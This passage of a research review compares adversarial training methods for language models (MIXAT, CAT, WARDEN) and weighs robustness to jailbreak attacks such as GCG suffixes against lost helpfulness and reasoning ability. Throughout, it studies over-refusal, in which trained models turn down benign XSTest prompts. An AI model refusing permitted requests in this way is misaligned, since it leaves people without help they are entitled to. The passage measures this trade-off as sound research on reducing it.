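Methods that reach the same robustness often lose different amounts of helpfulness. In *MIXAT*, for example, combining rewritten prompts with perturbed embeddings preserved more helpfulness than training on the two separately. On Zephyr, the combined version answered 74.0% of XSTest, compared with 47.2% for the separate version. At least one attack worked on 15% of harmful requests against the combined version and on 22.5% against the separate one. The combined version was also more robust on Llama 3, where it answered 40.0% of XSTest, compared with 32.8% for the separate version.

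Robustness on Zephyr differs by only three requests out of 40, while the XSTest results differ by 67 questions out of 250, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT's training improved the robustness of Llama 3, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Zephyr, but its effect on compliance varied. On Llama 3 and Qwen, the share of requests for which any attack worked fell by 10 percentage points, and compliance on XSTest rose by 6 to 8 points. On Zephyr, compliance fell from 74.0% to 56.4%.

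Changing the benign data, the refusal loss (as WARDEN does) or the balancing weight (as in ER-CAT) has also shifted the balance between robustness and helpfulness considerably, though many of those changes improved one at the expense of the other. In image classification, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images and the robust model learns to match those labels, both with and without attacks on the images. Training a chat model on its original replies to benign prompts is similar, except that the benign prompts are usually not attacked.

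A developer can also adjust the balance after training at almost no cost. *MIXAT* and CAT both use LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and trains a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. Scaling the correction gives

$$W = W_0 + \lambda A B$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained one. *MIXAT* tested values from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr. As $\lambda$ increased, robustness rose and utility gradually fell. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of utility, while values above 1 led to heavy over-refusal. A presentation of *MIXAT* describes this as a way to get several trade-offs from one training run. It takes much less compute than retraining with several balancing weights, although a fair test still requires separate attacks on each version.

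No model in *MIXAT*'s main results becomes robust without losing some helpfulness. Among the models where no more than 40% of harmful requests could be broken by any of the attacks, the one that refused least still refused 26% of XSTest prompts. Zephyr answered 94% of XSTest prompts when trained only on rewritten prompts, but GCG succeeded against it 55% of the time. The evidence shows that better methods can reduce the loss of helpfulness, but it doesn't show that they can eliminate it.

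### Larger models

In *MIXAT*'s results, CAT reduced helpfulness more on a larger model than on a smaller one, even though a larger model might tell harmful requests from harmless ones more easily. Compliance on XSTest fell by 49 points on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and by 57 points on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The MT-Bench score fell by 8 points on Zephyr and by 13 on Qwen.

Zephyr and Qwen differ in much more than size, and *MIXAT* made most of its design choices on Zephyr, so the settings may suit Zephyr best. Comparing the two Qwen models is a fairer test of the effect of size. With MixAT, the larger one was more robust and lost less on both MT-Bench (15 points compared with 23) and XSTest (52 compared with 59). With CAT, the larger one lost 10 points more on XSTest and about the same on MT-Bench. Two sizes with one training run each are not enough to establish a trend.

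*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), covers a much wider range of sizes, with Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as recognising spam, because even the smallest models do reasonably well on some of these before any attack. Only the Qwen models with at least 3 billion parameters initially refused more than 90% of harmful requests.

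Size alone did not make the classifiers reliably robust. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, but on harmful requests, larger Qwen models were consistently more robust. The Qwen models were chat models with safety training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from such training.

Their adversarial training experiments support that explanation. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, and they were often more robust to kinds of attack absent from training. But each example takes more compute in a larger model, and the smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of compute.

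Howe and colleagues also found that when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained. They measured how much compute the attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender trained for longer. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that the attacker only had to double their compute when the defender quadrupled theirs. Larger models started from a better position, so the defender could eventually have the advantage if the trend continued beyond the sizes they tested.

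These results are better evidence of how much compute robustness requires than of how much helpfulness it sacrifices. A spam classifier, like an image classifier, can't succeed by giving every input the same answer, and it has no equivalent of a chat model's evasiveness. If larger models really need fewer attacked examples, developers could use a smaller share of refusals or a lower balancing weight, which might preserve more helpfulness. Testing this would require varying α at several sizes of the same model family and measuring over-refusal each time.

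### Lost reasoning ability

Safety training can weaken the reasoning ability of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and counting refusals doesn't measure this loss. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that received reasoning training and then safety training. Their reasoning improved after the first stage but they became less safe, and the safety training then restored safety but weakened their reasoning, a loss the paper calls the safety tax.

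*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax precisely. If $J_r(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ its score afterwards, the tax is

$$\max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

The safety tax is the drop in a model's score after safety fine-tuning, so a model that falls from 80% to 74% on a set of mathematics problems has a tax of 6 points, and one that improves has none. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as something that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to a question that experiments should settle.

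Even the more careful definition can overstate how much safety training reduces helpfulness, because any further fine-tuning can make a reasoning model worse, for example if the new data contain short answers without intermediate steps. A control trained for just as long on benign data in the same format would separate the effect of the safety content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. If the score fell from 80% to 74% after safety training but to 76% in the control, only 2 of the 6 points would be due to the safety content.

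Some evidence suggests that the format of the safety data matters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data led to a better balance between safety and reasoning. It also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

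These remedies seem to reduce the loss without removing it. The 2025 survey describes a study of two safety datasets in which the dataset that made a reasoning model safer also damaged its general abilities more. It also reports that a slight loss remained even with methods designed to avoid it. In one comparison of remedies for ordinary chat models, merging models worked best. The simplest form of merging averages the weights of the models before and after safety training, which has the same effect as scaling a LoRA correction by a number between 0 and 1.

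Work on the safety tax mostly concerns ordinary safety training on fixed data, so it does not show how much adversarial training would reduce reasoning ability. CAT's fixed refusal could particularly harm a reasoning model, because it teaches the model to answer in a short sentence without intermediate steps. The utility loss would offset this only if the benign data included long reasoning. CAT's benign examples are ordinary conversations of at most 256 tokens, too short for most chains of reasoning to reach an answer.
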